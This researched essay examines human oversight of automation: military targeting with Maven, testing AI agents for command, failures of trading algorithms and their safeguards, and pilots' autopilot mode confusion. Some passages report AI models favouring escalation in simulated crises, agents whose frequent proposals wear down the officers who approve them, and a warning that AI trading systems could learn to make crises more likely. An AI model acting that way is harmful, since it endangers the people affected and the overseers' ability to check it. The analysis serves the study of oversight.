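People were supervising the system, but the Army had trained them to trust its software. Hawley, a researcher at the Army Research Laboratory, found that earlier tests had revealed the classification errors, but this information was never included in operator training. As engineers added automation over the years, the crews became supervisors, but their training still consisted largely of routine drills. According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), some of the skills officers needed to track aircraft had also atrophied.

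The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control. Hawley also wanted better training, because more control would help only if crews knew when to doubt the machine. Commanders also had to get an earlier decision right, the choice of operating mode, which looked like a technical setting but shaped every engagement that followed. They had weeks to ask whether a largely automatic system still suited a sky full of friendly aircraft, whereas a crew has very little time to judge an apparent missile.

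### Maven and the school in Minab

Maven, Palantir's AI-enabled targeting system, worked at much greater scale in the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on February 28, 2026. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

A single reviewer taking 1,000 targets in turn over 24 hours would have about 86 seconds for each, which is clearly too little to examine them properly. But the number of targets doesn't show how long anyone actually spent on each one. Fifty reviewers working in parallel would have had 72 minutes per target, and analysts may have studied many of the targets for months before the war. The number also doesn't show whether Maven found new targets or ranked targets that people had already chosen, which are very different jobs.

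On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school and its grounds in the Iranian town of Minab. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, reports that more than 150 people died, at least 123 of them children. President Trump publicly blamed Iran. Erfan, a commentator hostile to the Trump administration, summarises a Bloomberg investigation that drew on officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review. These officials cited flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staffing cuts and over-reliance on AI. The headline overstates AI's role, since it was one of several causes.

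Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The Pentagon could settle much of this by publishing its findings. Its investigation began in March and included interviews with service members involved in the strike, according to a CNN report relayed in the Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Members of Congress demanded the results in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), but Newsweek found that the Pentagon had still not released them by November 26.

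Without them, outsiders can't tell whether Maven proposed the school as a target, or whether a person checked it and made the same mistake. If the satellite images were out of date, more time might not have helped, because a reviewer could have studied them for an hour and still missed the mistake. A reviewer in that position needs newer images, or a rule against striking a site that nobody has checked recently.

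### Testing agents for command

The Pentagon is now extending its use of AI from targeting to broader advice for commanders. In June 2026 it launched Agent Network, in which AI agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options. Commanders still decide, but the agents influence which options they see, and AI models have favoured escalation in some simulated crises. The Pentagon has promised rigorous testing and oversight.

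That promise may be hard to keep, according to Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*. They examined 240 testing practices, mainly American, British and NATO ones, and identified eight assumptions behind them, including that testers can describe a system's possible behaviour in advance, that its objective stays fixed, and that results remain valid until somebody changes the system. Agents weaken all eight assumptions. For example, an agent with a lasting memory can behave differently next month even if nobody has updated its software.

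One of their scenarios shows how this affects the line between strategy and tactics. An agent proposes moving a maintenance unit from one support area to another. It also proposes moving the unit that protects the main attack, an hour before the attack begins. Testers usually save effort by grouping similar actions and trying one from each group. Both proposals reassign a unit, so a tester could approve the whole group after checking only the harmless one.

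In another scenario, an agent changes the priorities of several headquarters during a campaign. It may be responding sensibly to new intelligence, or it may have misunderstood the commander's intent. The new list of priorities would be the same in either case. As with the vehicle that took the detour, a commander can't recognise disciplined initiative from the outcome alone.

Requiring human approval does not remove the problem. Richard and colleagues describe an agent that reassigns units so often that the officers approving its proposals have the least time to review them when the fighting is most intense. As with the managers in Gans's model, a high approval rate would not show whether the officers were still checking the proposals. Richard and colleagues therefore recommend recording which proposals officers reject and why.

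Richard and colleagues think testing can still support narrower claims. Testers could show that an agent is fit for one limited role, examine the steps it took as well as its final answer, and measure how much its behaviour varies between runs. Software could check the most consequential actions against fixed rules before the agent carries them out. Some evidence would have to come from monitoring the agent in use, and approvals would expire. Richard and colleagues ran no experiments. They used public documents, so classified programmes may already have solved some of these problems. They also did not cover how to test whether a human can supervise such an agent.

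### The rules on autonomous weapons

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, last updated in 2023, sets out American policy on autonomous weapons. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets "without further intervention by an operator". Commanders and operators must be able to exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force, but the directive does not require a person to approve each target. A system that recommends targets to a person falls outside the definition, even if that person accepts every recommendation. The directive therefore barely addresses the kind of delegation that Maven and Agent Network involve.

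Hepworth and colleagues note that the United Nations expert group on autonomous weapons has replaced "meaningful human control" with "context-appropriate human judgement and control". On November 21, 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules, but they have not yet decided whether the rules will be legally binding. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that experts have two years to write the text. The United States had proposed taking five years to reach a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

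## What happens when trading algorithms act faster than their supervisors?

A trading algorithm can send thousands of orders to a stock exchange in the time an air defence crew has to judge a target. Nobody can approve the orders one at a time, so firms divide the work in advance. A person decides what to buy or sell and how much, then chooses an algorithm to do the trading. Markets have relied on this division for decades, and regulators have published detailed accounts of its failures.

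### Parent and child orders

Suppose a fund wants to sell a million shares in a company, and investors normally trade five million a day. If the fund offers them all at once, it will run out of buyers at the current price and have to accept less. If it sells slowly, it will push the price down less, but the price may fall for other reasons while it waits.

Traders call the fund's whole order the parent order. An algorithm splits it into many small child orders and sends them to exchanges over hours or days. A common type of algorithm sizes each child order by the number of shares usually traded at that time of day, according to the British bank regulator's notice on Citigroup (PRA's *Final Notice* (2024)).

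Almgren and Chriss (1999), in *Optimal Execution of Portfolio Transactions*, worked out how fast to sell. Their trader wants to minimise the expected cost of trading plus a penalty for uncertainty about that cost. When the trader can sell at very short intervals, the best plan is

$$x(t) = X\,\frac{\sinh(\kappa(T-t))}{\sinh(\kappa T)}, \qquad \kappa = \sqrt{\frac{\lambda\sigma^2}{\eta}}.$$

Here $X$ is the number of shares at the start, $T$ is the deadline, and $x(t)$ is the number still unsold at time $t$. The function $\sinh$ is the hyperbolic sine, $\sinh(z) = (e^z - e^{-z})/2$. The rate $\kappa$ determines how strongly the plan favours early sales, and it depends on three quantities:

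- $\lambda$ is the trader's risk aversion, meaning the weight of the penalty for uncertainty.
- $\sigma$ is the volatility of the price, roughly the size of a typical daily move.
- $\eta$ is the temporary price impact, meaning how much less the trader receives per share for selling faster.

In Almgren and Chriss's example, a trader has five days to sell a million shares priced at $50. The price typically moves by $0.95 a day, and selling an extra 50,000 shares a day lowers the price received by 12.5 cents. With $\lambda = 10^{-6}$ per dollar, $\kappa$ is about 0.6 per day. If the trader's risk aversion is ten times lower, $\kappa$ falls to 0.19, because it depends on the square root of $\lambda$. The formula then gives these sales, in thousands of shares:

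| Day | Risk aversion as in the example | Risk aversion ten times lower |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 454 | 240 |
| 2 | 252 | 213 |
| 3 | 143 | 193 |
| 4 | 87 | 180 |
| 5 | 64 | 174 |

The more cautious trader sells about 45% of the shares on the first day, and the less cautious one about 24%. Selling faster lowers the price received that day by about $1.14 a share instead of 60 cents, but leaves fewer shares exposed to a fall overnight. The number a person chooses to set the level of caution therefore changes the size of every later sale.

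In trading software, $\lambda$ represents how much risk the owner of the shares is willing to bear, although it can look like a technical setting. Setting it is therefore a choice of ends, which under the common proposal a person should make. Few people could say whether one millionth per dollar is right for them, so it would probably be more useful to show them the two columns above and ask which they prefer.

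A trader who recalculates halfway through a plan gets the rest of the same plan, because the model assumes that past price movements don't predict future ones. This holds only while volatility and price impact stay the same. If a company is due to announce its earnings on the third day, the trader does best to follow one plan until the announcement and choose the next when the result is known. For unscheduled events, Almgren and Chriss recommend watching the market and reacting quickly.

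### The flash crash of 2010

On May 6, 2010, American share prices were already falling because of worries about European government debt. At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company started selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. E-minis are futures contracts that track the S&P 500 index of large American companies, and selling them protects an owner of shares against falling prices. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) later investigated, and MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reproduces an edited summary of their report.

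The seller chose an algorithm set to target sales equal to 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, "without regard to price or time". It could instead have used a broker, entered the orders by hand, or chosen an algorithm that factored in price and time. The same company had made a similarly large sale within the previous year, using manual trading and several algorithms that factored in price, time and volume. The first 75,000 contracts of that earlier sale took more than five hours, while this entire order took about 20 minutes.

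The algorithm used high volume as a sign that the market could absorb more selling. But much of the volume came from high-frequency traders, firms whose computers hold contracts only briefly. They bought some of the first contracts the algorithm sold, then began trading contracts rapidly with one another. In one 14-second period, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. This trading raised the volume, so the algorithm sold faster.

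The E-mini's price fell by more than 5% in about four and a half minutes, and standing offers to buy fell to less than 1% of their level that morning. In Almgren and Chriss's terms, the price impact $\eta$ had risen sharply, but an algorithm that ignored price could not adjust. The Dow Jones index of leading shares dropped by nearly 1,000 points, which CNNMoney (2010) says briefly wiped out $1 trillion in market value.

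The main fault lay in the seller's instruction, since the algorithm followed it. The choice of algorithm determined how the company would sell $4.1 billion of contracts in a nervous market, so it was more than a tactical decision.

People still dispute how much the order mattered. The CME, which runs the exchange where E-minis trade, said the order was legitimate hedging and made up only 1.3% of the day's volume and less than 9% of the volume while it ran, according to a response quoted by the blog Misunderstood Finance (2010). The second figure is weak evidence that the order mattered little, because the algorithm was set to target 9%. A share of volume also understates the order's effect when other traders are passing the same contracts back and forth.

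A better measure is long-term investors' net buying and selling. According to the official summary, between 2:32 and 2:45 the net sellers among them sold more than 80,000 contracts and the net buyers bought about 50,000. The algorithm accounted for about 35,000 of the sales. Without it, sales and purchases would have been roughly equal if nobody else had behaved differently.

But the algorithm sold the other 40,000 or so contracts between 2:45 and 2:51, mostly while prices were rising rapidly. So large sales did not always push the price down, and the shortage of buyers mattered too. Chilton (2010), a CFTC commissioner, said in a statement titled *Crash Cart* that there was no single culprit, but that markets "went into shock" after the order. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues found in *The Flash Crash* that the most active high-frequency traders did not change their trading pattern when prices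 fell. American prosecutors later charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with contributing to the crash through large orders he intended to cancel. He pleaded guilty to fraud and market manipulation in 2016. The algorithm's sell order was probably an important trigger, but it would have done much less harm in a calmer market.

### Knight Capital in 2012

Knight Capital, an American brokerage, handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On August 1, 2012, its software lost the firm more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) describes how this happened.

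Knight had stopped using a piece of code called Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. Power Peg used a counter to stop sending child orders once they had filled the parent order. In 2005 Knight moved this counter elsewhere in the system and did not retest Power Peg. In July 2012 the firm installed new code for its order router, the program that splits parent orders into child orders and sends them out. The new code reused a flag (a yes-or-no setting) that had once activated Power Peg. A technician forgot to copy the new code to one of the router's eight servers, and nobody checked.

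When the market opened on August 1, customers' orders carrying the flag activated the old code on that server. The code kept sending child orders without counting the shares it had already traded. It turned 212 parent orders into about 4 million trades in 154 stocks, roughly 1,500 a second. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and owing about $3.15 billion of shares it had sold but did not own.

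Knight's system executed sound customer instructions incorrectly, and failures of supervision made the error far more expensive. An internal system had sent staff 97 emails mentioning a Power Peg error, starting about an hour and a half before the market opened. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. After the opening, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but the monitoring screen did not show the limit, and nothing stopped the orders when the account exceeded it. The volume of trades also made the screen's figures delayed and inaccurate.

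While staff searched for the cause, the router stayed connected to the market. In one attempt to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. This activated Power Peg on those servers too.

Knight had no written guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Its technicians could have stopped the orders without understanding the fault, but without such guidance they tried to diagnose it instead of deciding whether to stop. Disconnecting the router would have delayed real customers' orders, which is a reason to agree in advance on the conditions for doing it.

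### Citigroup in 2022

On May 2, 2022, a Citigroup trader in London wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million but typed 58 million into the field for the number of units instead of the field for their value. This created an order worth $444 billion, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority.

The trader checked one field on the screen to confirm the size. The field normally showed the basket's real value, but a data feed had failed, so the software multiplied the number of units by minus one. It showed −58,000,000, which the trader took for the expected figure.

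A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, of which only 18 were visible without scrolling. Some were for hard limits, which the trader could not override. Most were for soft limits, and the trader could and did dismiss these all at once without reading them. The warning that should have given the basket's total value showed that the value could not be found. But a second pop-up showed that about $196 billion of orders remained after the hard limits had cancelled the rest, and the trader clicked "OK".

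The algorithm began selling at 8:56. Within five minutes, an index of European shares outside Britain was down just over 4% from its previous close. The desk that normally monitored such orders was on leave, and the team covering for it did not escalate 284 alerts. That team was answering clients' questions about the falling market and checking news services for the cause. Another team, whose software filtered out most of the relevant alerts, emailed the covering team 20 minutes after the problem was over.

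The trader discovered the error at 9:07 on a separate screen that showed the desk's risk, and cancelled the order at 9:10 after several attempts. By then the algorithm had sold $1.4 billion of shares, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

The first error was in the instruction, and the execution algorithm worked as Citigroup expected. Supervision failed before the sale because the trader could easily dismiss the warnings, and again during it because nobody connected the alerts with the falling market. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which regulates large British banks, found that a trader involved in an earlier incident in 2020 had said the same pop-up warning appeared often because of problems with data and price limits. This is a case of approval fatigue, in which people look less carefully as similar requests pile up. An internal audit that year also found that nobody monitored whether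 traders in the region had good reasons to override soft limits.

### Why people did not stop the trading sooner

People had minutes rather than milliseconds to act in each of these cases. The flash crash took 13 minutes from the start of the order to the lowest price. Citigroup's order ran for 14 minutes and Knight's fault for 45. That was long enough to press a button, but the staff used the time to work out what was happening.

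Knight lost an average of about $10 million for every minute its fault continued. Sheridan distinguishes between monitoring, diagnosing and intervening, and diagnosis was the slowest of the three. Automation also made diagnosis harder. At Knight, the sheer number of trades delayed the monitoring reports, and at Citigroup, the order's effects on the market distracted the people who should have noticed the order.

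The PRA describes an earlier incident at Citigroup that began in January 2021, when staff turned off a check that another system already performed. Because of a software bug, this also turned off other checks, including one that detected duplicate orders. That May, an algorithm generated more than a million child orders in a single stock, at about 600 a second. The exchange noticed before Citigroup's monitoring teams, who received no notification because the check that should have produced it was off. A supervisor who relies on alerts from a safeguard therefore needs another way to find out that the safeguard has stopped working.

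### Limits, kill switches and pauses

Regulators responded by requiring software to enforce limits that people could not enforce in time. The SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, in November 2010. It requires brokers to have controls designed to block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, have an implausible price or size, or appear to be duplicates. Brokers must review these controls regularly, and their chief executives must certify them every year.

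European Union rules that took effect in January 2018 require similar limits before each trade. Firms must also have a kill switch that can immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders. If an algorithm repeats its strategy more than a set number of times, it must shut down until a designated staff member restarts it. Britain kept similar rules after leaving the EU.

Exchanges can also stop trading for everyone. In June 2010 the SEC approved a trial of circuit breakers for individual shares. If a share's price moved by 10% within five minutes, trading in it would pause across American markets for five minutes. Market-wide pauses already existed, but the flash crash had not triggered them.

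These measures depend on people to different degrees. Someone must choose a sensible hard limit in advance, but it then works even if nobody notices the error. A kill switch works only if someone decides to use it. A pause gives people or software time to reconsider, but they still have to decide what to do afterwards.

### Do these safeguards work?

The best evidence for limits comes from Citigroup's error, because the regulators traced what happened to the whole order.

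| What happened to the order | Approximate value |
|---|---|
| Hard limits cancelled it before it reached the algorithm | $248 billion |
| The trading system rejected it because of missing data or closed markets | $7 billion |
| Automatic controls suspended it during trading | $163 billion |
| It remained open until the trader cancelled it | $25 billion |
| The algorithm sold the shares | $1.4 billion |

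Automatic controls stopped about 94% of the order by value, while the teams responsible for monitoring stopped none of it. The algorithm's slowness also helped. It was spreading the sales over the rest of the day, so most of the order had not reached the market when the trader cancelled it. When speed is not essential, a firm can slow its trades in this way to gain more time to respond.

Citigroup's algorithm sold about 24 times as much as the trader had intended. The FCA concluded that a hard limit on the total value of a basket would have prevented the incident. The bank's equivalent desk in New York had had such a limit since 2013. Another control suspended trading in a share whose price had moved too far, but staff had raised its threshold from 5% to 15% during the market turmoil of March 2020, and nobody had reviewed it since. In a different Citigroup system, traders changed a limit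 about 985 times over 14 months without the required approval, though only 31 of these changes increased it.

Limits can work very well, but they need maintenance, and legal requirements do not guarantee that firms will maintain them. The market access rule already applied to Knight when its router failed. Knight had reviewed its controls by listing them and confirming that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Its chief executive had signed a certification five months before the failure. The Citigroup fine was the PRA's first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules, according to 11KBW (2024), the chambers of a barrister who advised it. But the PRA had been criticising Citigroup's controls for years, and in August 2020 it had written to firms about the importance of hard limits.

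Even a well-maintained limit catches only errors large enough to exceed it. After the incident, Citigroup set its new limit on a basket at $4 billion, nearly 70 times the intended order. If the trader had typed one zero too many, the $580 million order would have been far below this limit, and other controls would have had to catch it. A limit on size also would not have helped much in the flash crash, because the seller intended to sell 75,000 contracts. A limit on price could have stopped the seller's algorithm by blocking sales after the market had fallen too far.

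The evidence for pauses is more mixed. At 2:45:28 p.m. on the day of the flash crash, the CME's software automatically stopped trading in E-minis for five seconds. Prices stabilised when trading resumed and soon began to recover. The official summary credits the pause with relieving the pressure to sell, but this is a single case, and buyers might have returned at that price anyway. Five seconds is also too short for most people to understand what is happening, so other algorithms probably drove much of the recovery.

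Pauses within individual firms contributed to a second crisis. Many firms' trading systems had stopped automatically when prices fell too sharply, so that people could assess whether the prices were real, whether exchanges would cancel trades, and whether some catastrophe had happened they had not heard about. A significant number of firms then withdrew from the market completely. With so few buyers left, more than 20,000 trades were made at prices at least 60% away from their earlier level, including some at a penny a share. The exchanges later cancelled these trades. Each firm had a sensible reason to stop, but the market suffered because so many stopped at once. A market-wide pause avoids this problem because nobody can trade while others are deciding.

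There is no good way to calculate how often these safeguards succeed, because regulators publish reports on failures but a limit that blocks a typing error leaves no public record.

### AI agents in trading

The algorithms at Knight and Citigroup followed fixed rules, but an AI agent might choose its own goals or strategies. Central banks have begun to worry about this. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in *Financial Stability in Focus*, a report on AI in the financial system, that AI-based trading could lead firms to take similar positions and react in similar ways under stress, amplifying a shock. It also raised the possibility that AI models could learn that crises are profitable and act to make them more likely.

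This was mainly a warning about the future. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, only 2% of the AI uses that financial firms reported involved fully autonomous decisions. But agents have become much more capable since then, so the survey may be a poor guide to current practice.

Existing limits would catch some of an agent's mistakes, such as an order a thousand times too large. They would be much less useful against a harmful strategy made up of orders that each have a reasonable size and price. They also apply to one firm at a time, so they could not detect hundreds of firms' agents selling for the same reason.

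An agent allowed to choose how to execute an order would make the same decision that went wrong in the flash crash. It could pick an algorithm that ignores price because it would finish sooner. A firm that wants to delegate this choice could require every algorithm the agent can choose to stop selling below a certain price, and let only a person change that price.

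## Why do pilots lose track of what the autopilot is doing?

Airline pilots often don't know what their automation is about to do, and some have crashed aircraft that were following the pilots' instructions. This happens even though pilots are as well placed as anyone to supervise a machine closely. They train for years, sit directly in front of the displays, and have far fewer distractions on approach than the Citigroup staff who were answering clients' questions when they should have noticed the faulty order.

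### Three layers of control

A modern airliner gives its pilots three layers of control over the flight path. The top layer is the flight management system. Before departure the pilots enter the whole route as a sequence of points with altitudes and speeds, and the system steers from each point to the next. The middle layer is the mode panel, which handles the next manoeuvre. A pilot dials in a heading, speed, altitude or rate of descent and presses a button to make the autopilot follow it. The bottom layer is the hand controls.

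These layers roughly match Michon's three levels of driving, but pilots choose between them partly by how much time they have. In *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, a report for NASA, Sarter and Woods (1993) watched pilots fly a simulated Boeing 737-300. For a climb soon after take-off, 79% of the experienced pilots used the mode panel, because typing into the flight management system would have kept them looking down while the plane was near the ground. For an unplanned descent from 29,000 feet, 79% reprogrammed the flight management system.

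A mode is the rule the automation is currently following, such as "hold this altitude" or "descend at this rate". The autothrottle, which controls engine thrust, has its own modes. Pilots select many modes themselves, but others start without a command. When a climbing aircraft reaches its target altitude, the autopilot switches to holding that altitude. If a pilot of the 737-300 selects too steep a climb, the autopilot stops following the selected rate and switches to a mode that keeps a safe speed. A pilot can also change a mode by accident, for example by pulling on the control column.

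The main flight display shows the current modes as abbreviations and briefly draws a box around a new one. A pilot who misses the box may be mistaken about which mode the automation is in, and so about what it will do next. This is called mode confusion, and it can happen even when the equipment is working correctly.

### Air Inter Flight 148

On January 20, 1992, an Airbus A320 of the French airline Air Inter hit a mountain near Strasbourg at night, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. The captain had planned to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees, about 800 feet a minute, but the autopilot descended at 3,300 feet a minute.

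The French Ministry of Transport and Tourism's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993) describes how easily a pilot could have asked for a descent angle and got a descent rate, or the reverse. Both were set with the same knob and shown in the same window on the mode panel, where "3.3" meant an angle of 3.3 degrees and "33" meant a rate of 3,300 feet a minute. The digits were three times as large as the label that identified the mode. The button for changing modes was some way from the knob, and an identical button right beside the knob switched the altitude display to metres.

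The crew were also busy. They had prepared for a different approach and dropped it when the controller warned of a delay. The controller then guided them by radar, and they turned too tightly to line up with the runway. Air Inter's procedure was to select the angle mode before this turn, but the flight data indicate that the autopilot almost certainly stayed in the other mode.

Those data could not show what the captain was thinking, and the commission of investigation said it could not establish what had happened "with any certainty". It considered three explanations:

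- The captain believed he had selected the angle mode, but had forgotten to change modes or had pressed the wrong button. The commission thought this quite probable.
- He knew which mode was active, but dialled "33" from memory because he had said "3.3" in his briefing. The commission thought this quite probable too.
- The panel malfunctioned. The commission thought this not very probable.

Only the first is mode confusion in the strict sense. *Airbus A320-111*, a summary by the US Federal Aviation Administration, says that investigators did not conclusively establish the mode error, although many accounts of the crash treat it as settled.

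Some figures supported the commission's ranking. Reported incidents suggested that crews made errors of this kind, and failed to notice them for some time, about once in 100,000 flying hours. The known fault that could corrupt a selected rate of descent occurred about once in a million hours. Pilots probably did not report every error, so the true difference may have been larger.

In all three explanations, neither pilot noticed the descent. The impact came 58 seconds after the descent began. For about the last 40 seconds, the vertical speed indicator was amber. With 28 seconds left, the captain saw that the aircraft was going too fast and extended the airbrakes, but did not ask why it was accelerating. Nobody called out the height at nine nautical miles from the radio beacon, where the aircraft was about 550 feet below the permitted minimum. Both pilots were watching the sideways path, which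 did need correcting. A second supervisor adds little protection when both supervisors are watching the same problem.

The display made checking harder. Airbus taught pilots to confirm every selection on the main flight display, but that display did not show the selected angle or rate of descent. The needle on the vertical speed indicator stopped at 2,000 feet a minute, and at higher rates pilots had to read two small digits. The commission could not prove that this design caused the crash. In the conclusions quoted by the Aviation Safety Network, it said only that the design of the controls could have contributed.

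Inexperience probably mattered as well. The captain had flown the A320 for 162 hours and the co-pilot for 61. The commission cited an estimate that pilots need about 800 hours in a new-generation aircraft to form a clear idea of what they do and do not know about it.

### Asiana Flight 214

On July 6, 2013, an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 struck a seawall short of the runway at San Francisco in clear weather. Three of the 307 people on board died. The pilots survived, so investigators did not have to rely only on recordings. *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014), the report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), gives this sequence of events.

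The aircraft was too high. To descend faster, the pilot flying selected a mode that takes the aircraft to the altitude set on the mode panel. The aircraft was already below that altitude, so it began to climb. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This switched the autothrottle to a mode called HOLD, in which it no longer controls speed. Neither he, the instructor beside him, nor a third pilot observing noticed the mode change.

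Roger Cox, an NTSB investigator who worked on the accident, explains that Boeing created HOLD to give pilots more control. In older aircraft, a pilot had to disconnect the autothrottle before making a brief thrust adjustment. With HOLD, the autothrottle senses that the pilot has moved the levers and lets the pilot set the thrust. That is convenient for a pilot who knows about it, but this pilot believed the autothrottle was still controlling his speed.

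At 500 feet, Asiana's rules required the crew to abandon the landing unless the approach was stable. The speed was correct but falling, the engines were at idle, and the aircraft was descending at 1,200 feet a minute instead of about 700. The crew continued the approach. They realised at about 200 feet that they were too low and slow, but did not try to climb away until they were below 100 feet, when the aircraft could no longer recover. At 1,200 feet a minute, an aircraft loses 100 feet in five seconds.

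The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the crew managing the descent badly, unintentionally switching off automatic speed control, not monitoring the speed properly, and being slow to abandon the landing. It listed as contributing factors the complexity of the automation and poor descriptions of it in Boeing's documents and Asiana's training. Some of the explanation is inference, including that the instructor missed the change to the first mode because he was probably setting the flaps, and that fatigue likely made the crew perform worse.

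Asiana put more of the blame on the design. According to KQED, the airline accepted that the crew had failed to monitor the speed, but said they had reasonably expected the autothrottle to maintain it. American and European regulators had warned Boeing about the problem before the crash. The two positions are compatible, since a crew can fail to monitor a system whose design makes it easy to misunderstand.

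If both pilots' flight directors, which show how to steer, had been off at the same time, the autothrottle would have returned to holding 137 knots and prevented the loss of speed. The instructor switched them in a sequence that never had both off together, and few people would guess that this sequence could affect whether the autothrottle maintained speed.

### What pilots know and where they look

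Accident investigations cover only flights that go wrong, so they can't show how common these misunderstandings are. Sarter and Woods tested for them with 20 airline pilots on a simulated one-hour flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen were experienced on the 737-300, and six were finishing their training on it. During the flight, the researchers set tasks and asked questions designed to expose gaps in the pilots' understanding.

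Fewer than six of the 20 pilots had trouble with routine tasks such as changing the route. Unusual situations were much harder. Just before take-off, the researchers asked the pilots how they would abandon the take-off at 40 knots. At that speed, pilots must disconnect the autothrottle, or it will push the throttles forward again after they pull them back. Sixteen pilots left out this step, and one of the four who included it did not know why it was necessary.

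A pilot might have to leave the automatic approach mode at once to avoid a collision, even after the aircraft has locked on to the landing signals. When asked how to do this, seven pilots knew no method, and another seven suggested at least one method that works and at least one that doesn't. Later the researchers switched off the signal that guides the aircraft down to the runway. Its indicator simply disappeared from the display, and some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking straight at the display.

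Experience helped less than one might expect, as the two groups differed substantially on only three tasks. Sarter and Woods think pilots learn a set of methods that works on ordinary flights, so they rarely meet situations that would reveal their misunderstandings. The study was small, and on some questions the pilots only described what they would do. A pilot who forgot the autothrottle in conversation might remember it in flight on feeling the throttles move.

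Later research examined whether pilots notice mode changes. *What's it doing now?* (Mumaw, 2000), by a Boeing researcher, described a study that tracked the eyes of 20 experienced Boeing 747-400 pilots during a simulated one-hour flight. The researchers artificially changed the mode labels at several points to see whether the pilots would object. In the published results, pilots watched basic measures such as speed and altitude much more than the mode labels. They often failed to check the modes they had selected or to notice automatic changes. The Flight Safety Foundation (2008) reports Boeing research in which pilots missed 30–40% of the changes highlighted on the display.

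This way of watching is sensible most of the time, since an aircraft's safety depends on its speed and altitude. But they reveal a wrong mode only after it has started to affect the flight. Getting pilots to look at the labels would not be enough. Some pilots in the study saw a label without working out what it meant for the aircraft, and *Limitations on the use of eye-tracking data to understand operator awareness* warns that looking at an indication does not guarantee understanding it.

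### Which skills fade?

A supervisor who notices a problem may have to take over. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested whether airline pilots could still take over from the automation. Sixteen Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, flew a simulator with different parts of the automation turned off. All had learned to fly and navigate without automation early in their careers. Only two said they ever practised flying with both the autopilot and flight director off, and none practised navigating with the older radio equipment.

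| Task | Error | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Flying the arrival by hand, without a flight director | Left the assigned course | 1 of 48 assignments |
| | More than 300 feet off the assigned altitude | 5 of 48 assignments |
| Navigating without the flight management computer | Misjudged the point for abandoning the approach | 7 of 16 pilots |
| | Flew the wrong heading afterwards | 6 of 16 pilots |
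| | Went below the minimum altitude | 3 of 16 pilots |
| Handling a faulty altimeter | Followed it away from the assigned altitude | 12 of 16 pilots |

The pilots retained their manual skills better than their cognitive skills. They could operate the radio equipment, but lost track of where they were and what came next. Only one of the 16 completed the navigation tasks without an error. The tasks were not equally difficult, so the percentages don't precisely measure how much each skill had faded.

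The instrument failures are the most relevant to a supervisor. Casner and colleagues disabled the warnings that would normally identify a fault. All 16 pilots said something was wrong with the altimeter, but only 11 compared it with the other altimeters in the cockpit. When all the airspeed readings failed, 15 pilots slowed the aircraft until the stall warning went off. In response to the first warning, 14 lowered the nose, but only five added thrust. Most pilots eventually worked out the cause. As at Knight Capital, the main difficulty was in responding to a problem after someone had noticed it.

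About every two minutes, Casner and colleagues also asked the pilots what they were thinking about. With the flight management computer on, their thoughts were unrelated to the flight 20% of the time, compared with 5% when they navigated without it. The pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors, and mind wandering accounted for about 30% of the difference in errors between pilots. One explanation is that pilots who follow along while the computer navigates maintain their own navigation skills. But the study did not test anyone before they started using automation, so pilots who are easily distracted may always have been worse navigators.

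### Bainbridge's ironies and the safety record

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge anticipated much of this in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), an article mainly about industrial plants. Designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, but they leave people the parts that they can't automate, including monitoring the machine and taking over when it fails. People are bad at watching something that almost never goes wrong. When they have to take over, conditions are likely to be unusual and to demand more skill than normal operation, but they have had little practice because the machine usually does the work. So the more reliable the automation, the more a company may need to spend on training the people who back it up.

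*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined 18 experiments to test a similar idea. It ranked automation by how much of the work it did, from gathering information, to analysing it, to choosing an action, to carrying it out. More automation improved routine performance and tended to reduce workload. But people had worse situation awareness (their grasp of what is happening and what will happen next) and coped less well when the automation failed. The harm was most likely when the machine went from analysing information to choosing the action. This suggests that reading an AI agent's analysis and then deciding is safer than approving the agent's decision, though it takes longer.

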